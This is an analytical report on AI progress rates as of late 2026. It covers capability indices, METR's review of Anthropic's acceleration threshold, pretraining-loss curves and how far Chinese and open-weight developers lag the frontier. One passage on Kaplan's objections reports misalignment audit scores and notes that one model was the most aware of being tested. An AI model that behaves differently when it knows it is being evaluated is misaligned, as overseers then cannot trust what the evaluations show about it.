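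The public scores partly support this. OpenAI's pace since GPT-5 is at most about 1.2 times its pace over the previous year. But the comparison is not quite fair, because most of OpenAI's increase in AI use came after July, and research done that recently would have had little time to affect a released model. A flat count of experiments might also reflect a shortage of chips or researchers choosing fewer and better experiments.

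If AI labour was not the main cause, something else must have made each unit of research effort yield more progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks reinforcement learning did this to some extent. A sceptic about AI labour should then raise their estimate of what extra effort can achieve once AI contributes heavily. Davidson also sees a doubling without extra compute as evidence against the strongest claims that experiments will hold research back, though a bottleneck could still appear later.

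### Whether Anthropic has passed its own threshold

Anthropic now considers itself to have met the threshold in its safety policy for a doubling of progress. Zinner quotes a share-offering document of November 10, 2026, in which Anthropic bases this judgment on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in the launch document for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had treated that model as below the threshold, with some uncertainty.

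The policy allows for this difference because Anthropic can either observe a doubling or expect one. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic would also reach the threshold if it developed a model that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, but it did not think Mythos 5.2 was close to that.

In August the company had taken the opposite position. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also included the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

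METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Its error margins were too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR acknowledged in its review that the July models might already have crossed the threshold, but according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Anthropic's public wording was technically accurate but gave readers no idea how close the estimate was to the threshold.

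Cotra argued on November 6, four days before the new filing, that Anthropic had already met the test. METR had found progress at about twice the earlier pace and thought AI was probably the main reason it was continuing. Cotra took these findings to satisfy the policy's two main conditions. The second is easier to meet because it requires only a plausible and substantial contribution from automation. METR's 80% estimate comfortably meets it, even with wide uncertainty.

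The condition about pace is closer to being met. METR's central estimate from the AECI is 1.9 times the earlier pace, and the public scores give 1.7 to 1.9, so the index alone falls slightly short of a doubling. The required pace could be higher, because the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained pace rather than the average. For example, Anthropic's public scores rose at a rate of 17 points a year over the eight months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If eight months counts as sustained, a doubling would be 34 or 35 points a year, well above the recent rate of 25.

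Cotra's conclusion therefore depends on METR's overall judgement, which draws on evidence the public cannot see. Anthropic's determination also depends on evidence that is not public. The filing does not identify the future models the company has in mind or give their expected rate of improvement, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material Anthropic redacted.

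## Pretraining loss as a check that does not use benchmarks

Unlike the ECI, METR's time horizon and the other measures so far, pretraining loss does not depend on tasks that somebody chose and scored. OpenAI and then Anthropic published their loss figures in late 2026. OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did before, which seems to strongly support a new acceleration. But it was almost flat through 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI's index scores were rising quickly.

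During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge quantity of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to score the result. For each token in a test text, take the probability p that the model gave to the token that really came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

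perplexity = e^loss

Loss is measured in nats per token. If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, its loss is 0.77 and its perplexity is 2.15, roughly the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI uses "log-perplexity" to mean loss.

Pretraining loss has not saturated the way benchmarks do. It has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, but the newest models are still lowering it. Loss is also harder to target than a well-known benchmark, provided that the test text stays private. Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team preferred loss to benchmarks. The team reasoned that a model must have found structure in the world to predict unseen text well.

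The scale of pretraining loss is no more natural than that of a composite index. Suppose the lowest achievable loss is 0.6 nats. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 then removes a third of the avoidable loss, while a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of what is left. The two steps are equal in nats but not in proportion, and neither measure shows how much more the model can do.

### OpenAI's curve

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from the company's own code that it had held out of training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use loss as a shared measure for safety limits.

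GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The loss then barely changed for almost three years, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model, at 0.876. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, was little better than GPT-4. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and reached 0.761 with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. An unreleased model from the same month has a loss of 0.732.

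Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two joined lines to these data for METR, much as Epoch AI had done with the ECI. They left out the unreleased model. The best breakpoint was in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterward, or 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because the second line covers only nine months. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times.

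Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to a model's size, training data and computing power, would have predicted a slowdown. The textbook chapter *Scaling Laws* explains that the relation is close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the loss by about the same factor. If that factor were 0.95, a loss of 1.000 would fall to 0.950, then 0.903, then 0.857, with each step smaller than the last. A developer whose compute grew by the same percentage every year would see its loss fall more and more slowly.

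Such a law would produce METR's result only if effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms and data) started growing about eight times as fast on a logarithmic scale. The figure is higher than seven because the loss was already lower after the breakpoint, which makes each further reduction harder.

### Could the bend be an artefact, or a repair?

OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new method splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, an equally good model's loss per token rises from 0.91 to 1.01. The graph could then hide real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the early line too flat and METR's ratio too high. This would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

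OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised another objection, that recent models predict code better because they train on more of it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested whether the kind of text matters by measuring open-weight models' losses on text written after their training data ended. Losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text were strongly correlated, and each predicted ECI scores about equally well. That makes Ord's explanation less likely, though OpenAI's mix of training data may have changed more than the open-weight developers' mixes did.

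A different objection accepts the bend but attributes it to an ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 Astra followed some months later, which left enough time for another large training run. On this account, OpenAI applied a backlog of human research and unused computing power in quick succession. gw does not claim to be certain of this, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

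The longer record partly supports this. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the loss fell by 0.08 in about a year. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, it fell by an average of only 0.04 a year, even with the steep drop at the end. The recent pace of 0.156 is still faster than either, so a backlog would have to account for a lot of progress in a short time.

### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with the company's own pretraining losses. 机器之心 lists them together with AECI scores. It dates Fable 5.2 to September, but the table uses November, when Anthropic released the model.

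| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | — |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | — |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
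| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic also tests on its own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not the levels, as oaoage notes. 机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as clearly steeper in 2026. Among released models, the contrast is sharpest with the flat stretch from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet. The loss fell by an average of 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Claude Mythos Preview, which reached 0.250 in April 2026. From there to Fable 5.2, it fell by 0.022 a year, or about 0.03 a year using the September date. Either way, the change in pace is far smaller than OpenAI's.

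Pretraining loss does seem to have fallen faster among the unreleased models. It fell by 0.013 in about three months, or 0.05 a year, while their AECI scores rose by 10.5 points. But this compares only three models over one autumn, and an unreleased model appears on the graph earlier in its life than a released one.

Anthropic's steadier record also fits gw's account of OpenAI. GPT-4 and Claude 1 both came out in March 2023. By November 2026, OpenAI's best released model had a loss 16% below GPT-4's, and Anthropic's had a loss 24% below Claude 1's. Comparing percentages removes the difference in units, but the losses were still measured on different text. We would expect these percentages if OpenAI had fallen behind in pretraining and was recovering.

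Anthropic's gains do not seem to come from using more computing power per model. According to 机器之心, the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the growth in capability.

### What loss leaves out

Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pachocki adds that it gives early warning of abilities that nobody has written a test for yet. But Kaplan objects to using it as the basis for a limit. His first objection, that loss misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, matters most for measuring pace.

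OpenAI's models show how much that can be. The losses below come from OpenAI's published curve, and the AECI scores come from Anthropic. The last column gives Epoch AI's September scores on the public index.

| Model | Release | Loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
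| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss, about five weeks of progress at the pace before 2026. But they differ by 22 points on the AECI and 18 on the ECI, more than a year of progress at the frontier's recent pace. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Anyone who had tracked only OpenAI's loss would have missed the step-up of 2024 and ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

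The mismatch continued well after the first reasoning models. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5 by Mowshowitz's reading of the graph, but its ECI score was 21 points higher. Anthropic's models also show no fixed ratio between loss reduction and score gain. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 AECI points higher than Fable 5 though its loss was only 0.002 lower, while Fable 5.2 scored 2 points higher than Opus 5.5 with a loss 0.006 lower.

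Ivanov estimated how much of the progress in open-weight models does not show up in pretraining loss. For 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov predicted each model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. The formula explained 90% of the variation. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the overall open-weight frontier. About half of the progress (95% interval: 35 to 75%) therefore came from something other than better pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether the same share applies to the closed models at the frontier.

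Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse if a limit depended on it. They could change the final stage of training, or use a training objective other than next-token prediction, without weakening the finished product. Customers do not pay for low loss, but to lower its ECI score, a developer would have to sell a worse model or lie about it. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be very capable. This matters more for future limits than for the curves published so far, because developers had no reason to inflate loss before anyone proposed a cap.

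The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, an approach Kaplan considers riskier. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, the score for misaligned behavior fell as the pretrained model got stronger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested.

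### Does the fall in loss support a new acceleration?

The ECI has not sped up nearly as much as the fall in OpenAI's loss. If half of the frontier's 14 points a year had come from falling loss, and that half had become seven times as fast, the ECI would now be rising by more than 50 points a year. Ivanov cites an Epoch AI frontier trend of 16.6 points a year. OpenAI's AECI scores rose by about 24 points a year from GPT-4o to o3, while its loss was flat, and by about 17 a year from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, a period that includes all of the steep fall in loss.

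The two measures also show their clearest speed-ups at different companies. For index scores, the clearest recent speed-up is at Anthropic, where the fall in released models' loss has sped up only modestly. For loss, it is at OpenAI, where index scores have risen only slightly faster than before. OpenAI's loss also began falling faster only after both changes in index pace that nostalgebraist describes. So the loss data add little to the case that the indices have already entered a second acceleration.

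They are better evidence that one is coming. Reinforcement learning can achieve more with a stronger pretrained model, and developers may need several rounds of it to get the full benefit. A comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-4.5, neither of them a reasoning model, suggests that further gains could follow. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower, and it scored 10 AECI points higher. At that rate, the drop in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would correspond to a gain of about 50 points, whereas the actual gain was 27. But one pair of models is a weak basis for estimating the rate, and some of GPT-4.5's advantage probably came from nine months of other improvements.

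Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, a range OpenAI would reach in about February or March 2027 at METR's estimated pace. If the index scores of OpenAI's models are still rising by 15 to 18 points a year at that point, gw's explanation of a repaired pretraining programme will look more likely than a lasting acceleration.

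## Is the lead between developers narrowing?

The gap between first and second place on the ECI has hardly changed since 2024. Behind the top two, six developers stood within about two points of one another in August 2026, and three of them were Chinese. Some of the six have been gaining on the leader, while others have been falling further behind. The answer also depends on whether one measures the lead in points or months.

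### Points and months

The gap is the difference in index points between two developers' best models on one date. The lag is the time between the date the frontier reached a score and the date a given developer reached it. If the frontier rises steadily, a simple formula links them:

gap = frontier's pace × lag

When the frontier gains 6 points a year, a developer six months behind trails by 3 points. The same lag equals 7 points when the frontier gains 14 points a year, and 14 points when it gains 28. So if the leader is accelerating, a follower that reaches every score six months later falls further behind in points.

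The same gap in points can correspond to very different gaps in time. DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, were both 3 points behind the frontier when they came out. GPT-4 had passed V2's score almost 14 months before V2's release, while OpenAI's o1 had passed R1's score only 34 days before R1's release. V2's lag was longer because the frontier barely moved in the year after GPT-4.

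The gap in index points shows how much better the best available model is today, though its size depends on the index's unit. The lag in time stays the same however the scale is stretched, and it indicates roughly how long an ability stays exclusive to the leader.

Lags can change abruptly because the frontier rises in steps. o1 raised the record from 136.6 to 142.7 in one day, so the lag for any score between those figures is counted from that day. If R1 had scored 3.1 points lower, its lag would have been over four months instead of one. A lag also grows by one day each day until the follower releases another model. On July 15, 2026, the best Chinese model was seven months behind the frontier. The next day, the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and the Chinese lag fell to 4.4 months.

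### Two leaders and a pack

The table compares eight developers on two dates, using the September scores from Epoch AI. A developer's lag is the time since the frontier passed its best score.

| Developer | August 7, 2025 | Gap | Lag, months | August 13, 2026 | Gap | Lag, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 150.0 | 0 | 0 | 161.7 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| xAI | 146.9 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
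| Google | 145.8 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 157.1 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Alibaba | 144.8 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| Anthropic | 144.4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 162.5 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 142.0 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| Moonshot | 140.6 | 9.4 | 7.7 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Meta | 133.0 | 17.0 | 10.8 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.2 |

Averaged over every day, the best developer's lead over the second best was 2.7 points in both the year to August 13, 2025, and the following year. The lead seems to have narrowed when only two days are compared, from 3.1 points on August 7, 2025, to 0.8. But OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, and its lead over xAI had been only 0.6 points the day before.

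Google's position also depends on the date chosen. It was 7.9 points behind on August 12, 2026, and 5.4 behind the next day, when Gemini 3.7 Flash came out. Its average daily gap grew slightly, from 4.0 points in the first year to 4.5 in the second.

The clearest convergence is among developers lower in the ranking. Meta cut its gap by almost 10 points and Moonshot by more than 4. The distance from third place to seventh shrank from 5.3 points to 2.2, but third place fell further behind first, from 4.2 points to 5.2.

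The lead has also passed between developers less often than some headlines suggest. The Decoder reported 17 changes at the top since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, but in the September scores, eight of those were OpenAI beating its own record. From GPT-4's release to August 13, 2026, OpenAI led on 82% of days, Anthropic on 15% and Google on 3%.

### How firm is the order?

In August 2026, the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 ran from 159.3 to 165.8, and the interval for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro from 159.0 to 164.9. If their errors were independent and roughly bell-shaped, Fable 5 would have about a 61% chance of being the more capable model, which is too low to support a claim that Anthropic was first. The order from third to sixth was just as uncertain, since Moonshot, Google, Alibaba and xAI scored within 1.2 points of each other, with intervals 4 to 5 points wide.

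However, one model is sometimes very likely to be better than another even when their intervals overlap. Kimi K3's interval, 154.7 to 159.7, slightly overlaps Fable 5's, but the same calculation gives Fable 5 a 98% chance of being better. For the order to reverse, Kimi K3's true score would probably have to be near the top of its interval and Fable 5's near the bottom of its own, and both are unlikely to happen together.

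Refitting the index can also change the ranking. In the scores Epoch AI used in May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 156.6 points, the highest score of any model when it came out in February. In the September scores, it had 154.6 points and ranked fourth at release. A later Epoch AI page, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, lists it in second place with 156 points.

The measured gaps moved even more than the ranks. GPT-5.5 Pro was 2.7 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro in May's scores and 7.1 ahead in September's, although neither model had changed. This 4.4-point revision is several times larger than the growth in Google's average gap over a year. The scores are better evidence that Google was behind in the summer of 2026 than of how quickly it was losing ground.

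### From August to December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI kept exchanging the lead in the autumn. Claude Fable 5.2 put Anthropic 5 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on November 9, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later, so that lead may have lasted only a few days.

Google's important release was Gemini 4 Argon, and the available evidence on it comes from other indices. On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among developers, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok, listed above as xAI), Moonshot and Z.ai. Less than four weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Google back in the top three. The new model scored 53, the same as GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, the last model Google released above its smaller Flash class.

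Google took longer than those four weeks to make seven months of progress. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Gemini 4发布！性价比“斩杀”GPT-6和Opus 5.5，重回御三家* (2026), Google spent six months refining Argon, and more than 100,000 of its staff tested it before the general release in mid-October. Google's seventh place in early September accurately reflected what it sold but probably understated what it could build.

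If Argon also matched GPT-6 Astra on the ECI, Google would have been about 5 points behind Fable 5.2 in November, close to its gap in August. This is a rough guess, because Astra's standing differs between the two indices. Argon's rank also varies between tests. 凤凰网 lists it first on the Vals Index, which covers economically important fields, and fifth on Agent Arena. Argon matched Astra's score on the Artificial Analysis index but used an average of 62,000 output tokens per task, compared with 27,000 for Astra.

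### How far behind are Chinese and open-weight models?

No Chinese model has led the ECI, which tracks models from 2023 onward. The next table gives the position of five Chinese models on the day each came out. All five are open-weight, though Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 as a paid service and scheduled the release of its weights for 11 days later.

| Model | Release | ECI | Gap, points | Lag, months |
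|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 124.6 | 3.0 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 7.6 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

From Kimi K2 Thinking to Kimi K3, the lag fell by more than two months while the gap grew by a point, so whether China was catching up or falling behind depends on which measure is used.

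Kimi K3 set off an argument about whether the lead is narrowing. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's front-end coding tests, and that American officials had earlier taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lead. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks in its headline and quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who argued that China had caught up.

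Mowshowitz disagreed in *On Kimi K3*, judging the model to be at least four months behind and probably six. He added that the lag was shorter than before, but that each month of it now contained more progress.

The case for a very short lag rests on small differences in score. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 had come out on June 9, so the lag on that index was about five weeks. On the ECI, Kimi K3 was 0.4 points below Opus 4.8 and 1.3 below GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed Kimi K3's score in March. The 90% interval for Kimi K3's score is consistent with a lag of 2.8 to 7.1 months, even if the American models' scores are exactly right.

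### Why the published lags differ

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had been three months and about 7 points behind since 2023. Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards repeated the estimate for Epoch AI with data from January to May 2026 and found a gap of four months and 8 points. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight, so these studies mostly covered the same trailing models.

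Much of the disagreement is about what counts as catching up. Emberson and Edwards compared models across many resampled versions of the index and counted an open-weight model as level with an earlier frontier model if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. This test favors the open-weight model and gives a lag of four months. Requiring a higher central score instead gives six months. The US-China study allowed a tolerance of only 1 point.

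The 8-point gap includes no such allowance. At 14 points a year, it equals nearly seven months of progress, so six or seven months better describes the typical distance in early 2026. The best open-weight model might plausibly have equalled the frontier as it stood four months earlier.

The studies also seem to measure lags from different starting points. Epoch AI's US-China study includes an example of a 14-month lag, from GPT-4's release to May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed it. This counts from the release of the model that the follower matched. Counting R1's lag the same way, from OpenAI's o1-mini, gives 130 days, which fits the study's minimum of four months. Counting from o1, the first model to pass R1's score, gives the 34 days in the table.

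#### Different followers and different tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. Its lag on the ECI was almost the same, at 8.5 months. But Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model released four days earlier, scored 1.8 points higher on the ECI and was five months behind. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* notes that V4 was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed, which doesn't mean it was the best in China.

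In November 2025, CAISI judged the earlier leader, Kimi K2 Thinking, the most capable Chinese model at its release, and the ECI also ranks it first among Chinese models available then.

Changing the index can halve a model's measured lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. On the ECI, GLM-5.2 scored 4.5 points below GPT-5.4 and its lag was 6.9 months. The forum post *How far do open weights trail the frontier* did a similar calculation with the ECI because its author considered the Artificial Analysis index crude. In the Artificial Analysis version of the post's graph, the lag collapses towards the end, which the author suggests may be due to the lack of an S-curve. The mix of tests also matters, and agent tasks and coding make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis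 index, according to FutureSearch.

In cybersecurity, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that UK AISI had put open models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported the same four-to-seven-month lag under a more hopeful headline. That lag is compatible with both headlines if cyber abilities are improving quickly, because a few months then make a large difference.

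By October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had become the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's separate cyber index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts its lag at six to seven months. It also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, a skill that few developers are likely to train for specifically.

#### A gap in percent

The smallest figure, from Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, is a 2.7% difference between the top American and Chinese models. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026), which reports this figure, describes the gap as largely closed.

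Percentage gaps mean little on scales without a true zero. In early April 2026, the frontier model scored 158.6 on the ECI and the best Chinese model was 7.7 points behind, a gap of 5%. If Epoch AI had set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 30 and GPT-5 at 50, the same gap would be 13%. The 2025 edition of the AI Index calculated its percentage gap from Arena ratings. If the 2026 edition's 2.7% has the same basis, it represents about 40 points on a rating of 1,500, and voters would prefer the American model in 56% of comparisons. That is a valid measure of preferences on everyday requests, and it is compatible with a lag of half a year.

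### What public scores leave out

Developers who train towards well-known tests look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared results on eight private benchmarks, whose questions are not publicly accessible, with those on nine public ones. Open models were eight to ten months behind on the private benchmarks and four to six months behind on the public ones. The exact difference is uncertain because the comparison used only about 110 results. Its direction, however, matches Epoch AI's caution that the index may understate the gap.

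If the same four months applied to Kimi K3, its true lag would be about eight months and its gap about 10 points. Mowshowitz also expected the model to perform worse in practice than on its benchmarks, all of which Moonshot ran at maximum effort.

Benchmarks that a developer selects for its own announcement need extra care. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted the results Moonshot published for Kimi K3. The model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Fable 5 usually did better than Kimi K3, even though Moonshot chose the tests.

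Unreleased models also make the gap between developers look smaller than it is. In November 2026, Anthropic's best internal model was about 7 AECI points ahead of Fable 5.2, or nearly three months of progress at the pace METR measured for the company. A developer that releases its best work quickly would look nearly three months closer to Anthropic than it was.

The bias matters less when comparing Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, because all three test models internally before release, though they may hold them back for different lengths of time. It probably matters more for open-weight developers. They may have unreleased models too, but a company that is behind and trying to win users has less reason to delay a release. Adding three months to Kimi K3's 4.4-month lag gives more than seven months, before any correction for benchmark-targeted training. Both corrections are rough and vary by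 model, but both would lengthen the lags measured from public releases.

### What pulls developers together

Training methods spread quickly between developers. DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic all released reasoning models within six months of OpenAI's first ones, so the new training method behind these models gave OpenAI a lead of only a few months.

Matching a result also takes less computation than reaching it first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 score within 0.2 points of each other. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's model took 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, while DeepSeek's, released three months later, took 4.0 × 10²⁴, about an eighth as many. These estimates leave out failed experiments, some of which a later developer can avoid because it already knows the goal is reachable.

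A developer can save effort by distilling a competitor's model, which means training on its answers. Mowshowitz believes Kimi K3 is "somewhat distilled" and finds its later training closer to the frontier than its pretraining, which would fit distillation. Distillation may also explain the model's weakness in cybersecurity, reported by The Decoder. American developers restrict what their public models will do in that area, so a model trained on their answers would have fewer good examples to learn from.

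Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, which helps the companies that hire them and can narrow some gaps between developers while widening others. FutureSearch reports that a wave of senior researchers left Google in 2026 and considers this a serious threat to the company's models. Google's recovery with Gemini 4 suggests that the losses had not yet done lasting damage, although much of the work on that model may have been done before the departures.

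### What pulls them apart

The strongest argument for a lasting American lead is the country's greater computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. These shares overstate Chinese developers' disadvantage somewhat, because they can rent chips abroad. The Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and scaling01 calls it by far the largest open-weight model. If Chinese developers need bigger models to keep up, the shortage of chips will matter more than it did for DeepSeek-R1.

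AI-assisted research could widen leads further, because a developer can use its best model months before anyone else. Keeping that model private would also stop competitors from distilling it. But developers behind the leaders also use AI this way. According to 凤凰网, in the weeks before Gemini 4's general release, Google's engineers used it to submit over 35% more agent-written code and had to undo nearly a third fewer changes. If every developer's own models help about equally, AI assistance speeds everyone up without changing the lags between them.

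In a hypothetical example of the two outcomes, a follower starts 5 points behind a leader, and both gain 14 points a year. Then either the leader alone speeds up to 21 points a year, or the follower speeds up too and keeps the same lag.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader speeds up: gap | 5 | 12 | 19 |
| Only the leader speeds up: lag, months | 4.3 | 6.9 | 10.9 |
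| The follower keeps its lag: gap | 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| The follower keeps its lag: lag, months | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

The gap in scores grows whether a new acceleration is limited to one company or shared across the industry, so a growing gap is poor evidence that one developer is pulling away from the rest. The time lag between developers differs in the two cases, so it is useful for judging which is happening.

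The lags up to August 2026 don't show a consistent narrowing or widening. Those of Google, xAI and Alibaba grew by one and a half to two and a half months in a year, while those of Moonshot and DeepSeek shrank by about as much and Meta's shrank by more. These lags also predate the scores that suggest a second acceleration. A Chinese developer that had kept Kimi K3's lag of 4.4 months would have scored about 162.5 when Fable 5.2 reached 174. That gap of 11.5 points would have been more than twice Kimi K3's in July, even though the lag in months was the same.

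To keep that lag, a Chinese model would have to match GPT-6 Astra's 169 by mid-January 2027 and Fable 5.2's 174 by late March.
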